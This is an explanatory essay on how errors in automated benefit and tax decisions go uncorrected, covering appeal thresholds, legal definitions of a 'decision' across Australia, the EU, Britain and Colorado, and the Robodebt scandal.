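# Automated decisions too small and too many to be noticed: how errors escape correction, and how oversight could keep up

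## How a wrong automated decision comes to be noticed

An automated decision is an outcome for a person that software produces or largely determines, using fixed rules, a statistical model or an AI agent. Benefit offices, tax authorities, banks and insurers make millions of these decisions a year, many involving modest sums. Somebody has to notice a wrong decision before anyone can correct it.

Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, offers an ordinary example. Employers report wages to the tax authority, and software at the Department for Work and Pensions uses those reports to calculate each month's award. According to the consumer site MoneySavingExpert, the department first goes by the date it receives a report, not the date the worker was paid. If a shop worker's employer files a few days late, two months' wages can fall into one assessment period. The software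 then treats her as having earned twice her usual pay and reduces her award. Her award already varies with her hours, so she assumes the figure is right and never asks about it. Errors connected with wage reports affected about one in 18 working claimants in 2022, and MoneySavingExpert thinks the real number is probably much higher.

That story doesn't involve machine learning, and neither do many of the best documented cases, including Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against benefit recipients by matching their records with tax data. Simple rules and data feeds can do a lot of damage because of volume, meaning the number of decisions a system makes in a given period. The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a British charity, recalls in *Universal credit and access to justice* that early in the pandemic the DWP processed nearly one million claims in a fortnight, partly because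 its computer system calculates awards automatically. That speed got money to people in an emergency, but it also spreads mistakes across many claims.

A systematic error is a mistake in a rule, model or data source. It affects every case that follows the same decision pathway, meaning the same sequence of rules or model steps, whereas a caseworker who misreads a payslip harms one household. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, a study of legal challenges to algorithms, sees some advantage in this, since identical decisions across thousands of cases leave a pattern that an investigator can verify. But the pattern is visible only to someone who can compare cases, and a claimant sees only their own award.

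She has suffered a wrongful denial, meaning a refusal, cut or suspension of something she was entitled to. A correction mechanism is any process that can find such a decision and put it right. The four that matter most here are appeal, audit, press coverage and legislation. Each has a threshold of notice, below which an error does not trigger it. Much then depends on salience, which is how much attention a decision or error attracts from the people affected, officials, reporters and legislators.

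### Fire alarms and police patrols

Political scientists studied a version of this problem long before benefits software. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* that the US Congress could control its agencies even though it seemed to put little effort into watching them. Their argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, the legislature "examines a sample of executive-agency activities" on its own initiative, whether or not anyone has complained (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual*, 2026). In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, object to them and seek remedies, and it acts once somebody has objected.

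The manual's example of a patrol is the annual budget hearing. Its example of an alarm is the 2014 scandal over waiting lists at American veterans' hospitals. CNN and the department's inspector general reported on veterans who had died waiting for care, and Congress then investigated and passed a law.

Appeals, most press coverage and the legislation that follows it are fire-alarm oversight. Audits can be either fire-alarm or patrol oversight. An audit that an agency orders after a scandal is a response to an alarm, while a random-sample audit, which fully re-examines decisions drawn by chance, is a patrol.

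Magazinnik (2020), in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of MIT lectures, explains why a legislature would prefer to wait for fire alarms. Legislators want to claim credit and win re-election, and fire alarms let them examine only what their constituents care about and leave the work of monitoring to others. The system is therefore designed to respond to the issues voters care about, which McCubbins and Schwartz counted in its favour because it makes agencies answer for those issues. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, also make a serious case against constant patrols, noting that direct monitoring takes time and effort that legislators could spend elsewhere and partly defeats the purpose of delegating work.

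Errors can go unreported because of who has to raise the alarm. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, observes that fire alarms are by definition the groups that an agency's decisions affect. She contrasts organised interests, which have the expertise to understand what an agency is doing, with unorganised ones, which must first spend resources to find out. Benefit claimants who are each underpaid by a few pounds are among the least organised. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, draw on work by the economist Canice Prendergast to add that complaints are biased in one direction, because clients complain when an agency denies them something but keep quiet when it grants them something, rightly or wrongly.

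These models have another gap, which may be the important one for small automated errors. They assume that a person or group knows about the bad decision, or could find out, and address whether that party will report it truthfully. The shop worker does not know and has no reason to look. If nobody in her position knows, the department receives no complaints, just as it would if every award were correct.

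### The appeal threshold

Now take someone who has noticed. Whether she appeals depends on a rough sum, even if she never writes it down. Let p be her own estimate of the chance of success, S the amount at stake, and C the cost of appealing in time, money and stress. She appeals only if

p × S > C, or, rearranged, S > C / p.

Suppose DWP records a Universal Credit claimant's rent wrongly, and she loses £20 a month for a year, or £240 in total. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) lists housing costs among the main reasons for Universal Credit underpayments. If she thinks she has an even chance of winning, an appeal is worth £120 to her. Citizens Advice's *If your Universal Credit is stopped or reduced* advises her to ring the helpline or ask for an explanation through her online account, find her tenancy agreement or payslips, send them in, and go further if the explanation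 doesn't satisfy her. If this takes ten hours and she values her time at £12 an hour, it costs her the full £120, even before counting any worry, so on these figures she is right to let the error go.

The rearranged form gives the loss above which an appeal is worthwhile. If she counts the trouble of appealing as a £150 cost and thinks she has a one in two chance of winning, the loss must exceed £300, or £25 a month for a year. If she thinks her chance is one in ten, it must exceed £1,500, so pessimism about winning raises the threshold just as more paperwork would.

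People do report that kind of pessimism. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), a paper on what automated systems could learn from administrative law, cites a survey of social media users by the communication scholar Sarah Myers West. In it, 245 people had chosen not to appeal against a platform's decision, some because they did not know how and others because they expected no response. In the 168 legal cases that Stewart collected, people who could get evidence about how the system had treated them won 101 of the 109 cases that had reached an outcome, while people without it won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that selection almost certainly explains much of the gap, since strong cases attract the lawyers who obtain evidence. Still, a claimant who cannot see how the system reached its decision has reason to think her chances are low.

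How hard it is to challenge a decision depends partly on the system's design. In its chapter on Universal Credit disputes, CPAG's *You reap what you code* (2023) finds failures of transparency, procedural fairness and lawfulness when claimants try to challenge decisions. The scholarly article *Universal Credit administrative burdens of automated welfare* also links the burdens on claimants to technical features of the system, which affect how claimants can obtain their legal entitlements.

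The formula does not account for people who appeal from anger or principle, or for £20 meaning more to a household with nothing spare than an hourly rate suggests. But it describes the DWP's own conduct rather well. According to MoneySavingExpert, the department usually does not recover an overpayment of £65 or less because recovery would not be cost-effective. If one person has had several small overpayments, the department adds them together and collects once the sum passes the limit. Claimants in different households cannot combine their losses this way. If ten thousand people each lose £240, the total is £2.4 million, but each person decides whether to appeal based on £240 alone.

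### The chain from error to correction

People appeal a decision only after several earlier steps. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980), a founding paper in the sociology of law, starts from an unperceived injurious experience, such as a cancer in someone who lives downwind of a nuclear test site and does not yet know they are ill. To make a claim, the person must recognize the harm (naming), hold somebody responsible (blaming), and ask that party for a remedy (claiming). Only a small fraction of injuries lead to a claim, and most drop out early. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat suspect that naming may be the most important step. Kritzer, who studies how lawsuits develop, calls the first hurdle the "recognition barrier".

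The steps differ slightly for automated decisions, because an agency may never tell the person that it has decided anything. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) lists lack of notice, poor explanations and too little information about how to appeal among the failings that stop people from challenging an algorithm. This suggests a sequence of four steps. The share of wronged people who get a correction is the product of the shares who pass each step, each measured among those who passed the step before. The figures below are invented for illustration.

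| Link | Share who pass | People left out of 10,000 wronged | Corrections if everyone passed this link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives notice of the decision | 0.8 | 8,000 | 180 |
| Recognises the error | 0.3 | 2,400 | 480 |
| Appeals | 0.1 | 240 | 1,440 |
| Wins | 0.6 | 144 | 240 |

Multiplying the four shares gives 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.0144, so 144 of 10,000 people wronged get their money. None of the shares looks alarming by itself. An official who saw only the last row, with 240 appeals and a reversal rate (the share of appealed decisions changed in the appellant's favour) of 60 per cent, might conclude that the system makes a modest number of mistakes and corrects most of them.

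The final column shows how many more people would be helped if one link were repaired and the other shares stayed the same. A tribunal that ruled for every wronged appellant would help 96 more people. Getting everyone to recognise the error instead would help 336 more. Felstiner and his co-authors raised a similar concern that reforms to open up the courts help people who have already turned an injury into a dispute, and can leave the rest further behind.

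Myers West's survey suggests a higher figure for the third link than the invented tenth. In it, 230 people had appealed against a platform's decision and 245 had not, which is close to a half. Replacing the tenth with a half raises the chain's yield to 720 corrections, or about 7 per cent. But those users knew what the platform had done to them, and a missing post is easier to spot than a missing £20. The links also tend to weaken together, since a smaller loss is harder to recognise and less worth an appeal.

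The 144 are also not a fair sample of the 10,000. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, the law professor Aziz Huq argues that better-off people are more likely to appeal and that people can appeal even when the machine was right, so complaints give a partial and possibly distorted picture. He prefers compulsory audits of the whole tool.

Even if all 144 win, the rule that wronged them may stay in place, because an appeal decides whether one award is right, and an official can correct that award by hand. Steve Webb, a former British pensions minister, saw this happen with Universal Credit claimants who paid into personal pensions. The DWP should have deducted those payments from their income but did not. GB News' *DWP pension error leaves thousands at risk of Universal Credit underpayments* reports that Webb raised the matter in a newspaper column in 2024 and the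 department dealt with the individual cases put to it. More readers then wrote in with the same problem, and one of them got £110 a month more after Webb intervened.

The remedy for a systematic error is class-wide correction, which means correcting every affected case without waiting for each person to claim. Agencies resist this, sometimes for defensible reasons. *Making things right* (Anderson, 2023), a statement by Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes a child support system that had miscalculated parents' incomes. A single complaint in 2018 revealed the fault. The Ombudsman's office resolved that complaint, and the agency, Services Australia, says it repaired the software in June 2020. By then the fault had affected 47,488 cases.

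The agency first promised to reassess all of them. In 2021 it decided not to review 15,803 cases that had closed without arrears unless the customer asked. Anderson pointed out that people who did not know about the error were unlikely to ask. Correcting every case was difficult, though, because the error had cost one parent money through no fault of either, and reversing it could hurt the other. After the Ombudsman pressed the point, the agency agreed to write to those affected and invite them to get in touch. This fixes the first two links of the chain, but the third still depends on the customer.

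### Small losses, small totals and quiet losses

An error may be considered minor because the loss per person is small, because the total loss is small, or because the loss draws little attention. Discussions often conflate these, but different correction mechanisms respond to each. Whether anyone appeals depends on the loss per person. Auditors of public accounts look mainly at the total loss, and reporters and legislators look mainly at whatever has caught the public's attention.

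In one Canadian case, small individual losses added up to a large total. Between 2003 and 2010, the yearly adjustment of veterans' disability pensions used a faulty tax calculation. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Minister of Veterans Affairs issues statement on compensation for corrective adjustments* (2018) reports that more than 270,000 people were owed money and that up to C$165 million was set aside for them. That is about C$600 each, or C$7 a month over seven years, which is far too little to justify an appeal.

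The department had changed the calculation for future payments but had not corrected past ones. The back pay came after a check by the veterans' ombudsman. Benefits Canada's *Veterans owed $165 million due to accounting error in disability pensions* reports that the ombudsman's staff were checking the mathematics of the pension adjustment when they noticed that a provincial tax credit was missing from the department's worksheets. About 180,000 of the 270,000 people affected had died by the time of the correction, according to *Disability Pension Accounting Error*, a Veterans Affairs Canada briefing for the minister.

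An error can also be large for the person it affects but too small in total for an auditor to find. A claimant who loses £110 a month loses £1,320 a year and has good reason to appeal if she notices. But if the same fault affects only ten people in some rare family situation, the total is £13,200, which no auditor would find in a benefit that costs £79.2 billion a year. When the DWP reports what proportion of claims are wrong, it leaves errors of 10p a week or less out of the headline figure and lists them separately. That is reasonable for one claim, but 10p a week across a million claims would come to £5.2 million a year.

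A loss can be large on both counts and still go unnoticed. The New Zealand broadcaster RNZ reported in *Error means tens of thousands of beneficiaries underpaid* (May 2016) that an automatic payment error at the Ministry of Social Development had left tens of thousands of people severely underpaid or overpaid. The error went back more than 20 years.

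## What the law counts as a decision that can be challenged

A claimant who has spotted a loss and thinks it is worth challenging still needs a decision to appeal against, because courts and tribunals review decisions. Privacy and AI laws attach most individual rights to decisions too, usually only important ones. Benefits software also produces scores, flags, queue positions, payment holds and form letters, and countries define "decision" differently. If an output falls outside the definition, the agency may not have to notify the person, give reasons or review it.

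Five cases test a definition of "decision" well, because each can cost someone money without looking like an ordinary refusal. A fraud flag starts an inquiry and does nothing else. Software places a claimant low in a queue. A payment waits while somebody checks it. An agency never offers a benefit to a person who qualifies for it according to the agency's own records. An official approves a computer's refusal within seconds, so it is hard to say who refused.

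### The letter nobody decided to send

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including some A$335,000 in interest on late tax. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer typed some details into a computer template, and the system produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, a figure described as including interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid by the deadline. Months later the tax office told him that it had sent the letter in error and that he owed more.

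In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges read the tax office's letter much as the taxpayer had, as an agreement to settle his whole debt for the sum it named. Two of them still ruled against him, holding that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. The tax officer wrongly believed that he had no authority to waive so much interest and had reached no conclusion about it, so in their view no decision had been made.

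The third judge, Duncan Kerr, thought the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", because departments already used software for bulk decisions and involved people only on review. He also objected that an agency could now disown its letters by citing an officer's private thoughts. The majority replied that such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often, but Kerr doubted this. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal that October. In *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, Huggins (2018) uses the case to ask whether traditional doctrines still suit automated government.

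The ruling may have limited reach. Pintarich wanted to hold the tax office to a favourable letter, not challenge a harmful one, and the majority accepted that its test might not suit every issue. But a test that requires a mental process fits badly with software that handles thousands of cases without anyone thinking about them. Pintarich also had an accountant and lawyers, and several hundred thousand dollars was at stake. Someone who received a mistaken letter about A$40 would probably never have taken it to court.

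Legislators can close this gap by treating a computer's output as an official's decision, and some had done so long before 2018. Section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998, *Use of computers*, allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation, so the shop worker whose wages Universal Credit counted twice has a decision to dispute. Section 6A of Australia's social security administration law, listed in Services Australia's guide to the legislation, similarly lets the department's head arrange for computer programs to make decisions.

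Australian drafters now treat this as standard practice. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells agencies that a system making decisions under legislation needs express legal authority. The law should name a responsible person by title, usually a minister or a senior official, and provide that the system's decision is "taken to be made" by that person. The note warns agencies to take advice before automating decisions that involve judgement, such as whether someone has made reasonable efforts.

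These provisions work for final outcomes but do much less for the steps before them. Under Australia's main judicial review statute, courts generally look for a final or operative decision. The trial judge in Pintarich's case repeated the usual rule that "a step along the way" to a decision does not ordinarily qualify, and a fraud flag is such a step. In Britain, the 2013 regulations on benefit appeals similarly bar claimants from appealing to a tribunal against a decision to suspend payment. They can still complain or seek judicial review, but that is hard for someone waiting for money to pay this month's rent.

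Australia has no general law on automated decisions in government. In 2023, after Robodebt, a royal commission recommended considering one. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026, Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026) reported that the government would develop a framework. That September, Kate Chaney MP tried to speed up reform with her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), which proposed mandatory rules. Chaney (2026) said the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was preparing its own safeguards.

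A new Australian privacy duty with unusually wide definitions starts on 10 December 2026. The *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) from the OAIC, the national privacy regulator, explains that "computer program" includes simple pre-programmed rules and that failing to decide counts as deciding. The duty would cover a spreadsheet formula that ranks callers to a domestic violence hotline if staff relied on the ranking to choose whom to ring first, but not a formula that only works out a caller's age.

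So a queue position can count, but the person gains only a description of that kind of decision in the organisation's privacy policy. The duty carries no right to individual notice or to contest the outcome, whereas a Western Australian law in force since July 2026 provides for both notice and human intervention. Older disclosure duties have not worked well either. In 2025 the OAIC looked at 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four (17 per cent) disclosed in their required public information that they did so.

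### "Solely" automated and "similarly significant"

European data protection law gives people a stronger right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects them from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, which for contracts and consent include human intervention and a chance to contest the result.

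Both qualifying words exclude many decisions. The OAIC's paper describes guidelines from European regulators under which an effect must be "sufficiently great or important to be worthy of attention". That comes close to limiting the law to effects big enough to be noticed. Refusing a housing benefit easily qualifies because it affects a legal entitlement. A place in a queue qualifies only if the wait does real damage. The guidelines recognise that something trivial for most people can be significant for someone in financial difficulty. This helps a household that depends on every £20, but somebody still has to make that argument on its behalf.

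The word "solely" gives agencies an obvious incentive to add a person at the end of an automated process. The European guidelines try to prevent this by discounting token involvement and requiring that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the outcome. An approval that takes a few seconds ought to fail that test, although some cases are easy enough to review quickly, and how well people resist a computer's recommendation has to be tested by experiment. Because the agency holds the logs, a claimant who receives a letter with an official's name on it cannot tell whether the official spent ten seconds or an hour on her case.

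The EU Court of Justice closed part of the gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision and the lender could not explain the score.

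For benefits, the ruling matters most where staff almost always follow a risk score. Because the court accepted that a decision can occur at an earlier stage, an agency can no longer assume that Article 22 is irrelevant because an official signs the final letter. But the court did not change the test of how serious the effect must be. The SCHUFA applicant had lost a loan. If a flag leads only to a phone call from an investigator, the claimant still has to show that the call, or what came of it, affected her significantly.

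Britain has since rewritten its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The Act generally permits these decisions, subject to safeguards, whereas the earlier law banned them with some exceptions. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

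The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which puts the rule against rubber-stamping into the statute. It also lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful and what counts as similarly significant. They could use that power to include or exclude payment holds. The EU may also change the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that proposed amendments to it were still under negotiation when the EU's changes to its AI law took effect in July.

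### The AI Act regulates systems first

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their purpose. Its list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. This approach is suited to addressing errors that recur across many cases, because the main duties apply to the system whether or not any single decision looks important.

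Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Software that sorts claims by date of arrival would probably be exempt. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate traits such as their finances, behaviour or reliability. A fraud model that scores claimants would therefore be hard to exempt as preparatory work, even if an investigator makes every final decision.

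The Act's bigger omission may be ordinary software. The Act covers AI systems, and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Robodebt and Universal Credit's handling of wage dates both relied on fixed rules. Similar systems in an EU country would probably fall outside the Act, however many people they affected.

Where the Act does apply, the organisation using a high-risk system (the "deployer") must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people that it is using the system on them. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using the system. Article 86 gives individuals a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision. Again, the right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful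 to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Someone whom a model has flagged therefore cannot request an explanation under Article 86 until an official acts on the flag.

Most of this does not apply yet. White & Case reports that the duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027, to give businesses more time while technical standards are being written. The amended *Article 113* postpones the parts of the Act that contain the classification rules and the deployers' duties. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But it depends on a category whose rules do not yet apply, so it is hard to say what a claimant could obtain from it before the end of 2027. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make many existing systems comply.

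### Colorado's "consequential decisions"

Several American laws use the idea of a consequential decision. Colorado's is a good example because its legislature recently defined the term twice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the governor signed the new version in May 2026, before the original had taken effect. The new version applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

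The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines a consequential decision as one about a person's access to, eligibility for or selection for something in a listed field, such as public benefits, jobs, housing, lending or insurance. The software must "materially influence" the decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. This test avoids the problem with "solely", because an official's quick signature does not take a case outside the law when the software's recommendation still shaped the result.

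After an adverse outcome, the organisation has thirty days to describe the decision and the software's part in it. The person can have wrong data corrected, though not predictions or scores, and can ask for review by a trained person who looks at the underlying evidence and does not simply default to the computer's answer. The organisation has to provide that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

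The law's long list of exclusions bears directly on the five examples. Routine scheduling, administrative routing and customer service triage do not count unless they materially influence access or eligibility. The law also excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology, including identity checks. Calculators do not count as automated decision-making technology, and an agency could try to describe a benefit calculation that way, though it might not succeed. The law does include public benefits, but its duties fall on a "person doing business in Colorado", and the text does not make clear whether a state benefits agency is one.

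Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, which creates no new right to sue. This could suit small losses, because one action could deal with a practice affecting thousands of people who would never sue individually. The legislature gave the attorney general's department US$46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would require an extra 0.4 of a full-time post.

### Five outputs under four definitions

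The table applies each body of law to the five examples. Most entries are predictions based on the wording of the law, because courts have not yet ruled on these situations.

| Output | Australian review law | GDPR Article 22 and the UK version | EU AI Act, high-risk rules from December 2027 | Colorado, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud flag that only starts an inquiry | No: a step towards a decision | Unlikely, unless a serious outcome depends heavily on the flag | System probably covered if it profiles people; no explanation until a decision follows | Probably excluded as fraud prevention |
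| Place in a queue | Usually no | Only if the wait has serious effects | Emergency triage covered; a simple benefits queue probably exempt | Excluded unless it materially influences access |
| Payment delayed by a check | Usually no, though a court can act on unreasonable delay | Possible, if software alone imposes the delay and hardship follows | Unclear: delay is not on the list of uses | Unclear; probably excluded if the check concerns fraud or identity |
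| Benefit never offered | Usually no, because there is no claim to decide | Doubtful | System covered if it assesses eligibility; explanation doubtful | Doubtful: nobody has denied or reduced anything |
| Human sign-off lasting seconds | Probably yes | Yes, if the involvement is only token | Yes, if the system is high-risk | Yes, if the output affected the outcome |

Only the quick sign-off does well in every column. Drafters have evidently worried much more about rubber-stamping than about omissions, which are harder to define. Suppose an agency uses software to find pensioners who qualify for a heating grant, and the software skips everyone whose address is recorded in an old format. Those pensioners receive no refusal, so there is no date from which an appeal period could run.

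The OAIC raises the same question with a hypothetical job site that shows an engineering vacancy mainly to men. It asks whether a woman who never sees the advertisement has been the subject of a decision. Under Australia's new privacy duty, the answer could be yes, because a failure to decide can count as a decision. Colorado excludes advertising and search, which suggests the answer there is no.

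### Why laws set a threshold, and which harms it leaves out

There are good reasons not to treat every output as a decision. If each queue position came with a notice and a right of review, people would receive so many notices that they would stop reading them, including the one about losing their housing benefit. Allowing court challenges to every preliminary step could also delay the final decision, which may be what the claimant wants most. Staff time is also limited. If software produced ten million outputs a year and each took ten minutes to review, the reviews would take about 1.7 million hours, or roughly a thousand full-time staff. It seems plainly better for those hours to go to evictions, deportations and stopped benefits than to one-day delays.

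The staffing argument is weaker for reviews that happen only on request. If one person in a hundred asked for a review, the same agency would need about ten staff. But extending appeal rights to small outputs would then correct fewer errors than reformers might hope, because few people would use those rights.

A more basic objection is that these laws measure significance by how much one decision affects one person. The OAIC's paper invites views on whether personalised pricing becomes significant at a difference of 5 per cent, 20 per cent or more. Any such threshold would apply to each customer separately. If it were 5 per cent, a seller could overcharge a million people by 4 per cent without making a significant decision, though overcharging a single person by 30 per cent would count as one. The underpaid Canadian veterans would face the same difficulty under such a test, however large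 their combined loss.

Legislators could add a second test based on the total harm a rule or system causes, or avoid the question by creating a statutory duty to check cases at random. The AI Act contains a limited version of the total-harm test. Article 7 requires the European Commission to consider how intense the harm could be and whether it could affect many people when deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list. This helps the Commission choose which kinds of system to regulate, but it gives no rights to a person whose own loss is too small to count as significant.

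## Public inquiries into the large benefit scandals

In the best known benefit scandals, people faced losses that would count as significant under almost any legal test. Agencies demanded thousands of dollars or euros from them by letter. People could appeal these demands, and many did. Judges, lawyers and officials also correctly told the agencies what was wrong, often early. The errors still continued, in some cases for years. Public inquiries are the best source on why, because they can make officials testify and hand over internal emails.

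### How averaging created a debt

Australians who work while on working-age benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depends on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office holds pay figures for longer periods, often a whole year. Before Robodebt, compliance officers manually reviewed the cases with the largest discrepancies between the two sets of records, and often asked the claimant and the employer for more information. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the then head of the federal appeals tribunal, describes this older practice.

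Robodebt did away with most of that work. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes what replaced it. Software divided a person's annual pay by 26 and compared the result with the earnings she had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the Department of Human Services, which ran benefit payments, invited her to show that she had not under-reported. If she did not, the department demanded money back, for periods as far back as 2010–11.

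Take a woman who earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then leaves to study and claims a benefit from January to June. She has earned A$26,000 in 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and she has reported this truthfully. Suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, ignores the first A$100 of earnings, and falls by 50 cents for each dollar above that. (The real rules were more complicated.) For earnings y between A$100 and A$1,200, her entitlement is

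b(y) = 550 − 0.5 × (y − 100).

While she was claiming, she earned nothing and was entitled to the full A$550 a fortnight. The software instead divides A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, which would have entitled her to only A$100. It therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, when she owes nothing. Kyrou notes that the department also added a 10 per cent "recovery fee", which brings the bill to A$6,435.

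The average is also A$1,000 too low for every fortnight she worked, but that doesn't help her, because she wasn't claiming then. Averaging can miss real overpayments too. Someone who hid A$900 earned in a single fortnight would have received A$400 too much under the same rules. Spread over a year, the A$900 becomes about A$35 a fortnight, which is too little to reduce the benefit.

Averaging does little harm to people with steady pay, but departmental data showed that fewer than one in ten clients had stable fortnightly incomes (Carney 2026, *Australian Social Services Scandals*). Averaging was an obvious problem for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, according to an article on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy. The department had seldom averaged incomes before, and when it did, it usually had the claimant's agreement and other evidence that her pay was regular.

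Carney counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people and puts the amount the government initially had to repay or write off at A$1.751 billion, about A$2,200 per debt or A$3,300 per person. Many people never paid the full amount. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each. Those are large sums for someone on a benefit and, by the earlier arithmetic, enough to make an appeal worthwhile if the person thought she could win.

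### The warnings before the scheme began

Government lawyers questioned the legality of the debts before any letters went out. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes how, in 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law and policy, warned that a debt based on "annual smoothing" might not be consistent with the legislation. In the same year, the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated manually, and just over 95 per cent of them differed. The comparison doesn't show how large the differences were or who they favoured, but it was strong evidence against treating an average as proof of what somebody owed.

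In January 2015 an official at Social Services again advised strongly against the plan. Human Services responded by removing all references to "smoothing", "averaging" and a need for new legislation from its next draft briefing for the minister. In the final version, Human Services still told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan needed legislative change, but did not make the reason obvious. That March a Cabinet committee received the proposal, which included an assurance of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated", and the committee approved it.

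A pilot followed with 2,600 people. About 60 per cent of them did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, far more than the budget plan had assumed. Under Robodebt, the department fell back on the average when it heard nothing, so missing a notice helped to create mistakes as well as taking away the chance to correct them. Officials drafted a briefing on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it from going to her.

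Front-line staff also saw the problem. In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor and a help desk that the new process could not gather the information it needed to calculate debts properly. She took her concerns to her director, and in January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department. The royal commission, the public inquiry that reported on the scheme in 2023, found that the department head did not engage with her concerns.

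By then the scheme was drawing plenty of public attention, with newspapers and welfare groups attacking it throughout December 2016 and January 2017. The department answered that about 80 per cent of the initial letters it had sent since July had ended in a debt, and critics called the remainder a 20 per cent error rate. The critics were too generous to the department because they assumed the 80 per cent were correct, though averaging could produce a debt where none existed.

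In response to press attention, the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, made the online system easier to use and required a manual step before the department calculated a debt from an average. The department also renamed the programme and suspended averaging for some reviews until August 2017, but it did not abandon averaging. Newspapers had explained what was wrong by early 2017, yet the Australian Government, in its later response to the royal commission, said that most people were targeted after that. It counted 681,292 reviews under the renamed programme.

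### What happened to the tribunal's rulings

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which had two tiers. The first heard cases in private, normally without the department present, and did not publish its decisions. The second heard both sides and usually published its decisions. Either party could ask the second tier to review a first-tier decision.

Between 2016 and 2022 the first tier made 431 decisions in which it was not satisfied with a debt because the department had used averaging. In about 114 others it accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. Kyrou takes both numbers from the final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Shorten, then the responsible minister, told parliament that the first number was 424 and attributed this to the royal commission, but the figure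 in the commission's report is 431.

The department therefore lost about four in five of these decisions. It pointed to the other fifth as evidence of a real legal dispute, reasoning that it could continue averaging because not every tribunal member rejected the practice. The Canberra Times reports that the royal commissioner answered that the 114 decisions in the department's favour, unlike Terry Carney's ruling against it, did not consider the legal provisions that bore on whether averaging was lawful.

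Carney, a law professor and tribunal member for almost 40 years, made that ruling on 8 March 2017. He had ordered the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, left two of the questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. He ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. He ruled the same way in four more cases that year. The department did not appeal any of the five decisions and kept using averages.

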